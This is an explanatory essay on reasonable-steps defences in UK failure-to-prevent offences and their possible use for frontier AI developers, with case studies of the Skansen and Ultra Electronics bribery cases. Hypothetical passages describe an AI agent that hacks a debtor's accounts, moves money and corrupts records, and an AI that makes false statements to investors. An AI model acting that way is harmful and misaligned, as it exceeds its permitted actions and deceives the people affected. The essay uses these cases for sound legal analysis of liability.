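# What a reasonable-steps defence for frontier AI developers could require in practice

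## What a reasonable-steps defence is

A reasonable-steps defence frees a defendant from liability for a harm if the defendant proves that it took reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Legislators use it mainly in laws that apply to organisations. A prosecutor or claimant shows that the harm occurred and that the organisation must answer for it. The organisation then has to show what it had done to prevent the harm. The UK Parliament has created offences with this kind of defence for bribery, helping others to evade tax, and fraud. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes such an offence for companies that build advanced AI, whose systems can now do damage that no human ordered.

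### From the harm to the defence

The fraud offence in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has been in force since 1 September 2025 and is the fullest example of this structure. Lawyers call it a failure-to-prevent offence because the organisation's crime is failing to prevent someone else's fraud.

The offence arises when an associated person commits one of a list of fraud offences, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An associated person is an employee, agent or subsidiary of the organisation, or anyone else who performs services for it. If the organisation is large (it meets two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million), it is guilty of an offence of its own, and the prosecutor need not show that any director ordered the fraud or knew of it. The organisation has a defence if it proves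 that its prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that nobody could reasonably have expected it to have any.

The burden of proof (the duty to prove a point) therefore shifts partway through. The prosecutor must prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but the organisation must prove its defence only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), according to the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024). According to WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), which draws on the older bribery offence, a company negotiating a settlement may simply accept that the underlying wrong took place, whereas a jury in a contested trial would test every element of it.

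Slabe gives a practical reason for splitting the burden: "The onus sits where the evidence sits, with the company." An outsider can see the damage, but seldom the test results, the staffing decisions or the warnings that a manager overruled. Slabe describes this as negligence with the burden reversed. WilmerHale calls the same offence strict liability, because the prosecutor need not prove that anyone senior was at fault. But strict liability in its fuller sense applies however careful the defendant was, so an offence with this defence does not qualify.

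### Why AI systems raise the question

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. Section 199 does not apply when one of their models does damage on its own, because the section requires that a person committed fraud. An AI system is not a person in law and cannot be sued or prosecuted.

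In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money, so it makes them. The relevant offence requires that the company knew a statement was false, or was aware that it might be false and unreasonably took that risk. No employee read the messages, and the particular risk may have looked remote, so the company might well have committed no crime. The Commission calls this a "liability gap", but cautions that such gaps may not arise in practice and that the law already leaves many harms with nobody liable.

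In WilmerHale's example, a finance director approves an AI-drafted announcement that the company has won a contract, knowing that the parties are still negotiating. A court can ask what the director knew and whether ordinary decent people would call the approval dishonest, and it hardly matters that software wrote the words. Without the director, the case against the company would fail. American law is broader, since a company there answers for crimes that any employee commits within the job and for the company's benefit, but as Slabe points out, an AI system is not an employee.

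Civil law is less exposed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded in July 2026 that English courts can extend existing doctrines to cover most harm from AI. But according to the summary in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thought the developer of a general-purpose model would be unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable uses of it.

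A developer that had to prove it took reasonable steps would probably begin with its safety framework, its published account of how it tests models for severe risks and responds to any it finds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies that have one. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, sets one for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Eight of the twelve state conditions for halting development. A framework can help either side, because it shows that the developer thought about a danger and therefore knew of it.

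### One incident under five rules

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses American law using a hypothetical case in which a model told to make money hacks into bank accounts. A more detailed version of that case makes the differences between liability rules easier to see.

Suppose a frontier developer releases an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A wholesaler tells the agent to collect overdue payments. The agent breaks into a debtor's accounting system, moves money out and corrupts the records, at a cost of £2 million. Nobody at the developer or the wholesaler wanted this or knew of it. In 2 of the developer's 500 trials before release, the model had used a password it had not been given, and the developer had added an automatic monitor. The monitor flagged the break-in on a Saturday, but staff did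 not read the alert until Monday.

Under **strict liability**, the developer pays if the debtor proves its loss and proves that the developer's model caused it, regardless of the tests and the monitor. Existing law seldom goes this far. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that the courts are reluctant to add to the list. In England, the strict regime for defective products generally covers AI only inside a physical product. The taskforce thinks a hospital trust could also be strictly liable for a fault in a bought-in diagnostic tool, even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe.

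**Negligence** makes the developer's conduct relevant again. The debtor must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, and so caused a foreseeable loss. Those 2 trials in 500 would help with foreseeability. The parties would then argue about whether a careful developer would have had someone on duty at the weekend. If the debtor cannot obtain the rotas and the internal discussion behind them, its claim may fail for lack of evidence. If the developer was careful, the debtor bears the loss. The Law Commission reaches the same result in its example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Some such injury was arguably foreseeable, but makers who took every reasonable precaution have not breached their duty.

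Under a **reasonable-steps defence**, the parties still argue about weekend cover, but the developer has to prove that the steps it took were reasonable. A record showing that managers considered weekend cover, estimated how fast an agent could do damage and chose an automatic shut-off instead might be enough. Without a record, the developer probably loses. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that under negligence a company may avoid investigating or recording its risks, for fear of creating evidence for a future claimant. A developer that bears the burden of proof has a reason to keep records. The difference is smaller in practice, because English judges can already draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records left the facts uncertain.

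Under a **detailed rule**, nobody has to argue about whether the developer acted reasonably. By leaving the alert unread, the developer would break a regulation that required staff to review every serious alert within four hours, but if the regulation required only a working monitor, nobody would be in breach. Slabe accepts such rules for matters like reporting deadlines, where considering fault adds little. They are harder to write for safeguards that engineers replace every few months.

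A **safe harbour** protects a defendant who met a list of conditions set in advance. Suppose the list is a published safety framework, testing before release and a working monitor. The developer has all three, so the debtor recovers nothing, even after proving that leaving the alert unread was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that safe harbours weaken the incentive to do more than the list requires and could stop safety practice from developing while the field is still young. The Home Office says its fraud guidance is not a safe harbour, and that an organisation that follows it exactly can still lose if it ignored a risk specific to its own business.

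The table shows the result in the invented case, depending on the evidence about the developer's care. "Liable" stands for whatever consequence the law attaches, whether damages, a fine or a conviction.

| Rule | Evidence shows good care | Evidence evenly balanced | Evidence shows carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
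| Reasonable-steps defence | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Detailed rule (four-hour review) | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Safe harbour (conditions met) | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Negligence and the reasonable-steps defence differ only in the middle column. This difference matters a good deal for AI because even the engineers who built a model often cannot explain why it acted as it did.

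People disagree about whether the defence is better than strict liability. Slabe argues that a criminal conviction loses its force as condemnation if courts also convict companies that did everything right, and that convicting them would deter useful work. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing about compensation, think strict liability is most useful where courts would struggle to judge whether a company took enough care, or where a negligence rule would discourage companies from gathering evidence of risk. A legislature could accept both arguments by making developers pay for the damage however careful they were, but allowing a conviction only if they took too little care.

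### Three roles for the same words

The phrase "reasonable steps" appears in many laws that are not defences, and a decision under one of these laws does not apply straightforwardly to another.

In section 199 the words describe a **defence**. There has been a wrong, and the organisation must prove its procedures.

Elsewhere, a similar standard describes the **breach that a regulator or prosecutor must prove**. Gross negligence in Australian safety law is a severe example. In a New South Wales prosecution of a mining company, reported in Hamilton Locke's *Bad things come in threes*, the judge explained that the prosecutor must prove, among other things, that the defendant fell far short of the care a reasonable person would have taken. Doubt about the precautions therefore helps the company, whereas under section 199 it would defeat the company's defence. When a regulator loses a case of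 this type, the court has found only that the regulator did not prove a breach, not that the defendant's steps would have made out a defence.

The phrase "reasonable steps" can also describe a **free-standing duty**, which an organisation can break before any harm occurs. British employers have a duty to take steps to prevent sexual harassment. Littler reports that, under the equality regulator's guidance, an employer is unlikely to be complying unless it has carried out a risk assessment. An employer without one can therefore be in breach even if no harassment has occurred. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large frontier AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks that duty even if its models never hurt anyone. But a duty of this form does not itself make a developer liable for harm that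 occurs while it is following its framework.

The phrase "reasonable steps" can play more than one role for the same organisation. Burness Paull's *New harassment laws from October 2026* describes an imagined case in which the regulator asks an employer what it does to prevent harassment, and a tribunal then asks what it did to prevent the incident in a worker's claim.

### Wording and timing

Legislatures have worded the standard in different ways. The bribery offence, section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 (*Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*), requires "adequate procedures", which could suggest that any procedures that failed to stop a bribe were inadequate. A House of Lords committee concluded that "adequate" is no stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances". Ministers agreed, calling this "a distinction without a difference" in the UK Government's *Government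 response to the House of Lords Select Committee on the Bribery Act 2010*, but they would not commit to saying so in the official guidance and left the point to the courts. The texts still differ in one way, because only the fraud offence lets an organisation argue that it was reasonable to have no procedures.

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk, and lists the state of the art and the cost of implementation among the factors to weigh. This standard looks close to "reasonable in all the circumstances", though it specifies some of the circumstances.

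"All reasonable steps" is more demanding. This wording replaced "reasonable steps" in the duty on British employers on 30 October 2026. *Sexual harassment*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, explains that an employer can no longer choose some reasonable steps and leave out others. In one of its examples, an employer trains the team where a complaint arose but doesn't review an old policy or address the culture elsewhere, and very probably fails the test. According to BCLP's *Workplace harassment*, the employer must show that it could not reasonably have taken any further step. This could decide the invented developer's case. A court might find its testing and monitoring reasonable as a whole, despite the quiet weekend. But if the test is *all* reasonable steps, the debtor need only point to a weekend rota that the developer could easily have afforded.

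Ministers can also make an open standard more like a checklist. According to the UK Government's *Preventing workplace sexual harassment*, the new employment law lets them specify in regulations steps that count as reasonable, without making the list exhaustive.

Under section 199, the court looks at the procedures in place "at the time the fraud offence was committed", and the bribery defence likewise depends on what the company "had in place". Fixes made afterwards therefore cannot establish the defence, although WilmerHale expects that correcting a failure quickly may affect how seriously investigators view it. This timing rule should also protect defendants, because nobody could reasonably have expected them to take a precaution that was unknown until later.

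The choice of date matters more for AI than for bribery, because both the threats and the usual precautions change so quickly. A model released in March may cause harm in November, after researchers have published a way around its safeguards and competitors have adopted a better monitor. If the law judges the developer's steps as of release, the developer only needs to have taken reasonable steps by then. If the law judges them as of the moment of harm, as a statute that copied the wording of section 199 would, the developer has to keep its precautions current for as long as the model is in use. That is difficult when customers have downloaded copies that the developer cannot alter.

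## Skansen Interiors: the bribery defence before a jury

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, the UK's first failure-to-prevent offence, came into force in July 2011. More than six years passed before a jury had to decide whether a company had made out the defence. The jury ruled against the company, Skansen Interiors, a London office-refurbishment firm with about 30 staff.

### The offence and its guidance

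A company commits the offence when an associated person bribes someone to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. Under *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, the company can be guilty even if no one has prosecuted the briber. Unlike the later fraud offence, section 7 has no size threshold, and it covers foreign companies that carry on part of their business in the UK. As in a fraud case, the company must prove its defence, which is that it had "adequate procedures designed to prevent" such bribery.

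The offence avoids an old difficulty in convicting a company of bribery itself, which required an English prosecutor to show that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" was involved. Baroness Bowles said in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021) that the board structures of large firms made this "tantamount to impossible".

The Law Commission had originally proposed a narrower offence of negligently failing to prevent bribery, with no defence if the negligence was a director's. Parliament left negligence out of the offence. The barrister Allison Clare writes in the New Law Journal (2021) that the Commission's reasoning still helps to explain the defence. The Commission wanted to spare well-run companies that had made an isolated mistake, but not those whose carelessness showed that their systems were missing or inadequate. An isolated mistake might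 be, for example, an employee neglecting anti-bribery checks while distracted by a search for another job.

The Act also required ministers to publish guidance on suitable procedures. The Ministry of Justice's *The Bribery Act 2010*, issued in 2011, sets out six principles:

1. **Proportionality:** procedures should match the company's bribery risks and its size.
2. **Top-level commitment:** senior managers should make clear that they will not accept bribery.
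3. **Risk assessment:** the company should work out where bribery is likely to occur.
4. **Due diligence:** it should check the people who perform services for it.
5. **Communication:** it should make sure, through training among other things, that staff understand the procedures.
6. **Monitoring and review:** it should check how the procedures are working and improve them where necessary.

Ministers meant these principles as an outline for companies to adapt, not a list of requirements, but prosecutors have treated them more strictly. Max Hill, then Director of Public Prosecutions, told the House of Lords Select Committee on the Bribery Act 2010 that the principles "must be features" of any commercial organisation's procedures (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*).

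### The bribes and the report to the police

CMS, the law firm that defended Skansen, gives the fullest account of the case in *The jury is out on compliance in the first test*. In 2013 Skansen won two contracts worth a total of £6 million to refurbish offices in London. Its managing director, Stephen Banks, paid £10,000 in two instalments to Graham Deakin, a project manager at DTZ, the property company that had invited the bids. A further £29,000 was due when the work finished. The prosecution alleged that Deakin had passed Skansen inside information, recommended it to his colleagues, or both.

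A separate company sent Skansen invoices for surveys and drawings that nobody had produced. When someone questioned why the invoices were booked to the two projects, managers involved in the scheme told the accounts team to move them to an overseas subsistence code.

Ian Pigden-Bennett became chief executive in January 2014. Banks told him that the payments were for genuine services, but he was not satisfied and began an internal investigation. He found that Skansen had no anti-bribery policy and introduced one. Banks agreed to follow it, but a few days later he tried to pay the remaining £29,000. The company stopped the payment. Skansen dismissed Banks and its commercial director, reported the matter to the National Crime Agency and the City of London Police, and gave the police its documents, including confidential legal advice. Pigden-Bennett said in MLex's *Skansen was charged with bribery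 in UK despite self-reporting, former CEO says* (2018) that he had threatened to resign if the company did not report the matter.

Skansen stopped trading in 2014. In March 2017 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) charged it under section 7. Banks and Deakin admitted bribery offences and went to prison for 12 and 20 months respectively, but Skansen pleaded not guilty.

Because Banks was a director, the CPS could instead have argued that he was the company's directing mind and charged Skansen with bribery itself, an offence to which procedures are no defence. CMS suggests that the authorities were looking for a chance to challenge companies on their procedures.

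### The evidence on each side

Skansen's lawyers first argued that the company was too small and local to need elaborate controls. Everyone worked in one open-plan room, smaller than the courtroom. The lawyers also argued that staff did not need a detailed policy to tell them not to pay bribes. A junior finance clerk testified that the company expected honesty from everyone and that she had assumed her managers would be honest too.

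Skansen also had several long-standing written policies requiring staff to deal ethically and openly with outsiders, one of which hung on the office walls on laminated card. Invoices needed approval at several levels before payment. The two refurbishment contracts prohibited bribery and allowed termination if it occurred, and emails showed that Banks knew the rules. Skansen had stopped the largest payment, and its lawyers presented this as proof that its procedures worked.

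The prosecution concentrated on what Skansen had not done. The company had no policy specifically about bribery and had not responded when the Bribery Act came into force. It had not trained staff in its general policies or checked that anyone had read them. Nobody had explicit responsibility for preventing bribery. Few records from the time showed any effort to build the honest culture that the clerk described.

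Prosecutors also used Pigden-Bennett's reforms against the company. He had emailed the new policy to all staff, required them to click a button confirming that they would comply, and kept the replies. The prosecution contrasted this with the earlier practice. According to Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018), the prosecution also treated the new policy as an admission that the old arrangements were deficient. Allowing this argument gives a company a reason to delay improvements after an incident. The problem would be worse for a frontier developer, which may need to change a model's safeguards within hours of discovering a failure. A legislature copying section 7 could provide that improvements made after an incident are not an admission that earlier procedures were deficient.

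The new chief executive's investigation came after the company had won the contracts and paid £10,000, so the stopped payment was weak evidence of the procedures in place when Banks first offered a bribe. Clare adds that offering a bribe can complete the offence even if no money changes hands, so a company that blocks a payment may only have grounds for a lighter sentence.

The invoice controls failed because the people with authority to settle questions about invoices were in on the scheme. Someone noticed that the invoices looked odd, but Skansen had no documented way to bypass them and raise a concern elsewhere. CMS says that the prosecution did not rely heavily on the lack of such a route, although it seems closer to the cause of the failure than the missing policy does, since Banks had agreed to the new policy days before trying to break it. A senior colleague who had no part in the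 scheme stopped him after not accepting his explanation. An AI developer could have the same weakness if an engineer who questions a safety test can appeal only to the manager responsible for the launch.

Pigden-Bennett thought that no procedures would have stopped "rogue directors". Even if he was right, that alone would not have given the company a defence. The wording of section 7 requires it to prove that its procedures were adequate, which it cannot do just by showing that better ones would also have failed.

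After a two-day trial at Southwark Crown Court, the jury found Skansen guilty on 21 February 2018. The company had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment. According to Hogan Lovells' *Delusions of adequacy* (2018), Judge Taylor said she would have imposed "a substantial financial penalty" if the company had had money.

### Reading a verdict without reasons

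English juries do not explain their verdicts, and the judge in Skansen did not rule on what adequate procedures would have looked like. According to Clare, the judge told the jurors that the question was entirely for them and that "adequate" and "procedures" had their "everyday meaning". A Crown Court jury's verdict does not bind later courts, and WealthBriefingAsia's *The Bribery Act 2010* notes that the appeal courts will not consider the case. In July 2021, Clare could find no other contested trial of the defence.

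The verdict establishes very little. Because Skansen had the burden of proof, the jurors could have convicted it on evenly balanced evidence, without finding its procedures inadequate. We also cannot tell which gap in those procedures mattered to the jury. A company with a bribery policy but no training, or with training but no responsible manager, therefore cannot tell from Skansen whether its own defence would succeed.

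Lawyers nevertheless drew lessons from it. Hogan Lovells concluded that specific policies in line with the guidance are the only way to avoid prosecution, but one verdict on a company without such a policy cannot show that. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubted that the case was a precedent for anything. On their reading, a company with no anti-bribery procedures should not be surprised if a jury convicts it, which is about as much as the verdict supports.

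The trial is better evidence of how prosecutors think. They looked for a specific policy, a named person, training, and records to prove all three. Their later comments were consistent with this. According to Addleshaw Goddard, Camille de Silva of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles the largest bribery cases, spoke of the "high bar" for the defence. Hill told the Lords committee that the jury had "rightly convicted" Skansen. But Lisa Osofsky, then the SFO's director, said she would ask less of small firms than of a large bank.

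These views do not bind a court, but they matter to a company deciding whether to fight a charge or settle, because the prosecutor's opinion of its procedures will shape any offer. They also suggest that a prosecutor might ask a frontier developer who was responsible for the risk, whether staff knew what to do about it, and what the developer changed when the law or its models changed. The developer could not answer these questions with a published statement of values, much as the laminated card did not help Skansen.

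### "Adequate" or "reasonable"?

The dispute about the word "adequate" predates the Skansen trial. While Parliament was considering the bill, the government resisted an amendment to replace "adequate" with "reasonable". Baroness Bowles recalled that "adequate" was then thought to be the lower standard. Critics later feared it was the higher one, because jurors would treat any bribe as proof that the procedures were inadequate.

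Clare answers that this reading cannot be correct, because the defence would then never succeed. Lord Saville, the former judge who chaired the Lords committee, suggested that a judge would take "adequate" to mean "reasonable in all the circumstances". Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who had approved the first four bribery and fraud settlements, said he was happy to adopt this interpretation.

But a jury decides the question, and jurors may never hear the judges' interpretation. Amanda Pinto, a barrister and part-time judge, told the committee that a trial judge would probably tell jurors that "adequate" is an ordinary word and leave them to apply it. She feared they would take it to mean "sufficient" and so convict a company that had done everything it reasonably could. Pinto had not seen the Skansen transcript, but the judge in that case had given a direction close to the one she expected.

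Hill was content with the word "adequate". He thought it meant more to people in business than "reasonable", and he had seen no sign that the Skansen jurors struggled with it. Lord Grabiner, a member of the committee, suspected that prosecutors were also content with "adequate" because "reasonable" would help the defence more. Lord Thomas of Gresford had argued for "reasonable" in 2010 but now saw merit in the simpler question of whether the procedures were adequate.

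In March 2019, after 23 hearings and 61 written submissions, the committee praised the Act as "exemplary", according to UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 “an exemplary piece of legislation”, say Lords Committee* (2019). It found no difference between the two standards, so it did not propose changing section 7. For new offences, it preferred "reasonable in all the circumstances", the wording Parliament later chose for the fraud offence.

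Skansen might have done slightly better under the newer wording, which directs attention to circumstances such as a small firm's limited resources. The fraud offence would also have allowed it to argue that such a small firm did not need any procedures. It would probably still have lost, because a short bribery policy and a conversation with 30 people in one room would have cost almost nothing.

The choice of word may matter less than how much help the jury gets in applying it. Clare thinks that neither phrase gives jurors or companies much guidance, and that leaving the whole question to a jury makes results inconsistent and forces companies into "an expensive guessing game". Jurors can at least use ordinary experience to judge whether an office should have trained its staff. That experience would help them much less in judging whether a developer had tested a model thoroughly enough, so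 they would depend heavily on expert witnesses or an agreed industry standard.

To make the standard clearer for companies, the committee wanted the official guidance to include more examples and suggest procedures that would probably give smaller firms a good defence. It also wanted the guidance to say that every business needs a risk assessment, that all but the smallest will probably need tailored procedures, and that staff need training. Ministers refused. The Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019) argues that businesses vary too much for anything but general guidance, and that it would not be right for government or prosecutors to suggest procedures likely to provide a good defence. It says companies should ask their lawyers or, if they are small, their trade bodies. This keeps the standard flexible, but a company may not learn what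 it should have done until the prosecution presents its case to a jury.

### Prosecuting a company that reported itself

The CPS could have offered Skansen a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) instead of taking it to trial. A DPA is a court-approved settlement in which a company accepts penalties and conditions and the prosecution is suspended. Pigden-Bennett told MLex that the CPS considered a DPA but decided against it because Skansen was dormant and had no money for a fine. He said the company had offered to meet any conditions, or to be struck off the register so that it could never trade again.

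Clifford Chance points out that a company known as XYZ got a DPA in 2016 despite its lack of money, because its overseas parent supported it financially. Pigden-Bennett said that Skansen's group did not have enough money to do the same.

When asked to justify spending public money on trying an empty company, the prosecution said a conviction would "send a message" about the need for adequate procedures. According to CMS, the prosecution gave no other public-interest reason. Judge Taylor accepted this reason at sentencing and said there was a public good in prosecuting such cases.

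Critics, however, worried that the prosecution would discourage companies from reporting bribery, since the police knew about the bribes only because Skansen had reported them. Pigden-Bennett asked, "Is it really in the public interest to encourage people not to report now?" Barry and Richard wrote that if companies concluded they should not bother to report, the CPS had harmed its own interests.

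The outcome looked worse in comparison with Rolls-Royce's. Rolls-Royce had not reported its own bribery, which was far more extensive, yet it obtained a DPA and a 50 per cent reduction in its penalty because it cooperated so fully once the investigation began. It spent more than £123 million on its investigations, according to evidence to the Lords committee quoted by LexBlog. The same evidence suggested that DPAs suit larger businesses better. Leveson disagreed that size was decisive, since XYZ had only 25 jobs at stake. He also told the committee that reporting could never guarantee a company a DPA.

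The committee recommended a larger discount for companies that report themselves than for those that do not. Ministers "noted" the point without committing themselves, and in 2021 Lord Saville still saw a risk that companies would find "little or no benefit" in reporting.

There is little evidence that Skansen discouraged anyone from reporting. It consists mainly of predictions by lawyers and by a chief executive who said he would report again. Nine months after the verdict, Osofsky told the committee that large companies were coming to talk to the SFO. She credited section 7, saying that without it they would have seen little chance of a conviction. The threat of prosecution can thus encourage companies to report, if they expect to fare better by coming forward than by waiting to be found out.

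A law on frontier AI would face the same problem, since a developer will often be the first, and sometimes the only one, to know that its model has done something harmful. If the law relied on developers to report such incidents, it would need to specify in advance what a developer gains by reporting. Leaving this to a prosecutor's discretion, as in Skansen's case, gives a developer with weak procedures a reason to keep quiet.

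## Ultra Electronics: bribery procedures that existed but did not work

Skansen had no policy on bribery when its managing director paid the bribes. Ultra Electronics, a British defence and aerospace group with more than 4,000 staff, had policies on agents, bids and joint ventures and gave them some anti-bribery training, but it still had to accept that its procedures were inadequate. On 1 May 2026 a judge approved a DPA between the SFO and the group's parent company, Ultra Electronics Holdings, over three alleged offences of failing to prevent bribery in Oman and Algeria.

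Most of what we know comes from the *Statement of Facts* agreed between the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) and the company. None of the individuals in it has admitted misconduct, some deny involvement, and the SFO decided not to charge any of them. Mr Justice Hilliard (2026) stressed in *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd* that he had heard no witnesses and made no findings against anyone.

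### The payments

Ultra wanted a contract worth £150 million to £200 million to supply computer systems to two airports in Oman. From late 2009 its employees discussed paying 800,000 Omani rials, about £1.3 million, to a "third man" who could deliver a "knockout blow" in the bidding. A joint venture in which Ultra held 70 per cent won the contract in July 2011. The following year the joint venture made a consultancy agreement with an Omani company, Golden Way, and paid the 800,000 rials into one man's personal bank account.

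An early draft of the agreement described Golden Way's job as helping to win the contract. Three weeks after the joint venture had signed the contract, an Ultra manager sent out a later version that described the job as helping to carry out the contract. The SFO and Ultra agreed that one could properly infer that some or all of the money was for an official.

In 2016, a senior Ultra executive arranged agreements with local agents in Algeria to support two bids, one for airport systems and one for a government digital certificate system. Two agents were to share 30 per cent of the net value of the airport contract. On the certificate project, one agent was to receive $4 million and a former government minister $1.5 million. The executive also sent the agents roughly £40,000 from a personal account and an overseas company. Ultra lost both bids.

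This came to light through an outsider's complaint rather than an internal control. An agent's business partner threatened to sue Ultra for unpaid fees and mentioned "dubious" payments in Algeria. Ultra called in solicitors in early 2018 and reported itself to the SFO that March.

### How staff got round the procedures

Ultra had no formal process for assessing its bribery risks, including the risks of using agents and joint ventures. This may explain why its agents policy was, in the SFO's word, "generic". Ultra introduced that policy on 30 January 2012, about seven months after the Bribery Act came into force and three months before Golden Way sent its first invoice.

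The bids policy was stricter on paper. It called the approval of bids "a key part of the Group's internal control system" and required an authorised form for each bid. Investigators found no final form for the Oman project, then the group's largest by value, and only an incomplete draft for the digital-certificate project. For the Algiers airport, staff filled in the form in late 2017, several months after the bid was submitted. They wrote that the bid would involve no agent, although Ultra had already carried out limited checks on one.

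The late form was arguably worse than the missing ones, because an auditor who only counted forms would have found one for the airport bid and looked no further. A frontier developer would have the same problem if its staff wrote a model's safety sign-off after the model's release.

The agents policy required each business unit to keep an up-to-date list of its agents, but record-keeping was poor and nobody monitored the lists properly. According to the Serious Fraud Office's statement, employees, including some in senior positions, appear to have "easily circumvented or ignored" the policy. The statement gives the Omani payment as an example. Golden Way asked in three invoices for money to go to a personal account, and Ultra employees approved all three.

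Some staff raised doubts. In October 2011 the company secretary asked a divisional managing director how he knew that Ultra's Omani partner had always dealt ethically with the government. He replied, "I don't!" The partners had registered their joint venture nearly two months earlier. On 30 April 2012 the joint venture's new project director wrote that the coming Golden Way invoice "does not sit comfortably with me" and asked to discuss it in person in May. A colleague approved the first invoice on 3 May.

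Skansen had a similar weakness, since the managers in the scheme could settle any question about the invoices. Ultra does not seem to have withheld payment until questions about an agent were answered. A rule requiring this would have been easy to add, and it might have mattered more than a better-written policy.

Ultra had given some anti-bribery training, but its attendance records were limited and incomplete, apparently even after the Bribery Act came in. With records like these, a company cannot prove that the training reached the people who needed it, and it may not have reached them.

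Joint ventures were the other weak point. In its first guidelines on them, issued in February 2012, Ultra wrongly told staff that the Bribery Act covered only ventures in which the group held a majority. The Act's coverage depends on whether a person performs services for the company, so the size of a shareholding is not decisive. Ultra removed the error a month later, but the guidelines still lacked the detail needed for proper oversight. The executive behind the Algerian agreements was a full-time Ultra employee who also ran a joint venture that Ultra half owned, and the group had only limited oversight of people in such posts.

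The SFO did not rank these failings or identify one that would have defeated the defence by itself. It told the judge that the suspected bribery was "endemic and longstanding", so Ultra could hardly have presented itself as a well-run company that had made an isolated mistake, the kind of company the Law Commission had wanted to spare.

### The corruption index

One of Ultra's errors was purely arithmetical. Its agents policy required more extensive checks on agents in high-risk countries, which it defined as those scoring 4 or less out of 10 on an index from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. A lower score means more perceived corruption. Algeria scored 2.9 in 2011, so it was high risk.

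In 2012 Transparency International began to score countries out of 100 instead of 10, but Ultra left its high-risk threshold at 4. Algeria scored 34 that year, which would have been 3.4 on the old scale, well inside the high-risk band. Because 34 is above 4, the policy now rated Algeria low risk, along with a number of other countries that belonged in the high-risk group. The policy therefore did not require the stricter checks on the Algerian agents when the executive arranged for them in 2016.

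Ultra reissued the policy in March 2013, after the scale had changed, without correcting the number. Somebody could have found the error in a few minutes by checking the previous year's high-risk countries against the policy and seeing that it no longer classed any of them as high-risk. A review that only confirmed that the policy existed and had a recent date would have missed the error, just as a similar review could miss a capability threshold that no longer fits the test it is based on.

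We do not know whether the error affected the outcome. In November 2016 the executive told one agent that his company had failed the checks required by the "legal department", and then offered him $400,000 instead of $4 million. If failing those checks only reduced the fee he was offered, more thorough checks might not have ended the relationship either.

The error also made no difference for Oman, which scored 47 in 2012 and would have counted as low risk even with the threshold corrected to 40. A country score cannot reveal warning signs in a particular deal, such as a consultant who wants payment into a personal account. The missing risk assessment was therefore probably the more serious failing, although the index error is easier to explain.

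### The penalty

The penalty in a DPA has to be broadly comparable to the fine a court would impose after a guilty plea. The calculation starts with a figure for harm, which in bribery cases is normally the gross profit the company made or hoped to make.

For the two Algerian bids, the SFO used the profit that Ultra had expected, £1.461 million. The Oman figure was harder to calculate, because the customer terminated the contract in 2015 and Ultra reported a loss of £31.8 million. The SFO still counted the gain Ultra had probably intended, which it put at £5.329 million. This combined the joint venture's expected profit (£865,000), Ultra's profits on a related subcontract (£369,000) and a software licence (£3.447 million), and the payments to Golden Way, which the SFO did not accept as a legitimate cost. The judgment does not show the addition, but 70 per cent of the joint venture's profit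 and of the payments, plus the other two sums in full, comes to almost exactly that total.

| Step | Oman | Algeria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | £5,329,000 | £1,461,000 | £6,790,000 |
| Multiplied by 300% | £15,987,000 | £4,383,000 | £20,370,000 |
| After the 45% discount | £8,792,850 | £2,410,650 | £11,203,500 |
| After a further 10% reduction | £7,913,565 | £2,169,585 | £10,083,150 |

The multiplier of 300 per cent is the starting point for high culpability. The SFO chose that category because the offending involved corruption of government officials and lasted for years. The sentencing guidelines treat "some effort" to prevent bribery as a sign of lesser culpability, and the SFO accepted that Ultra had made some. But Hilliard agreed that this was not enough to move the company into a lower category, so Ultra's old procedures did not reduce the multiplier or give it a defence.

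Ultra received the 45 per cent discount for its admissions and cooperation. The final 10 per cent reflected the overlap between the offences and applied to what remained after the first discount, so the total reduction in the penalty was 50.5 per cent.

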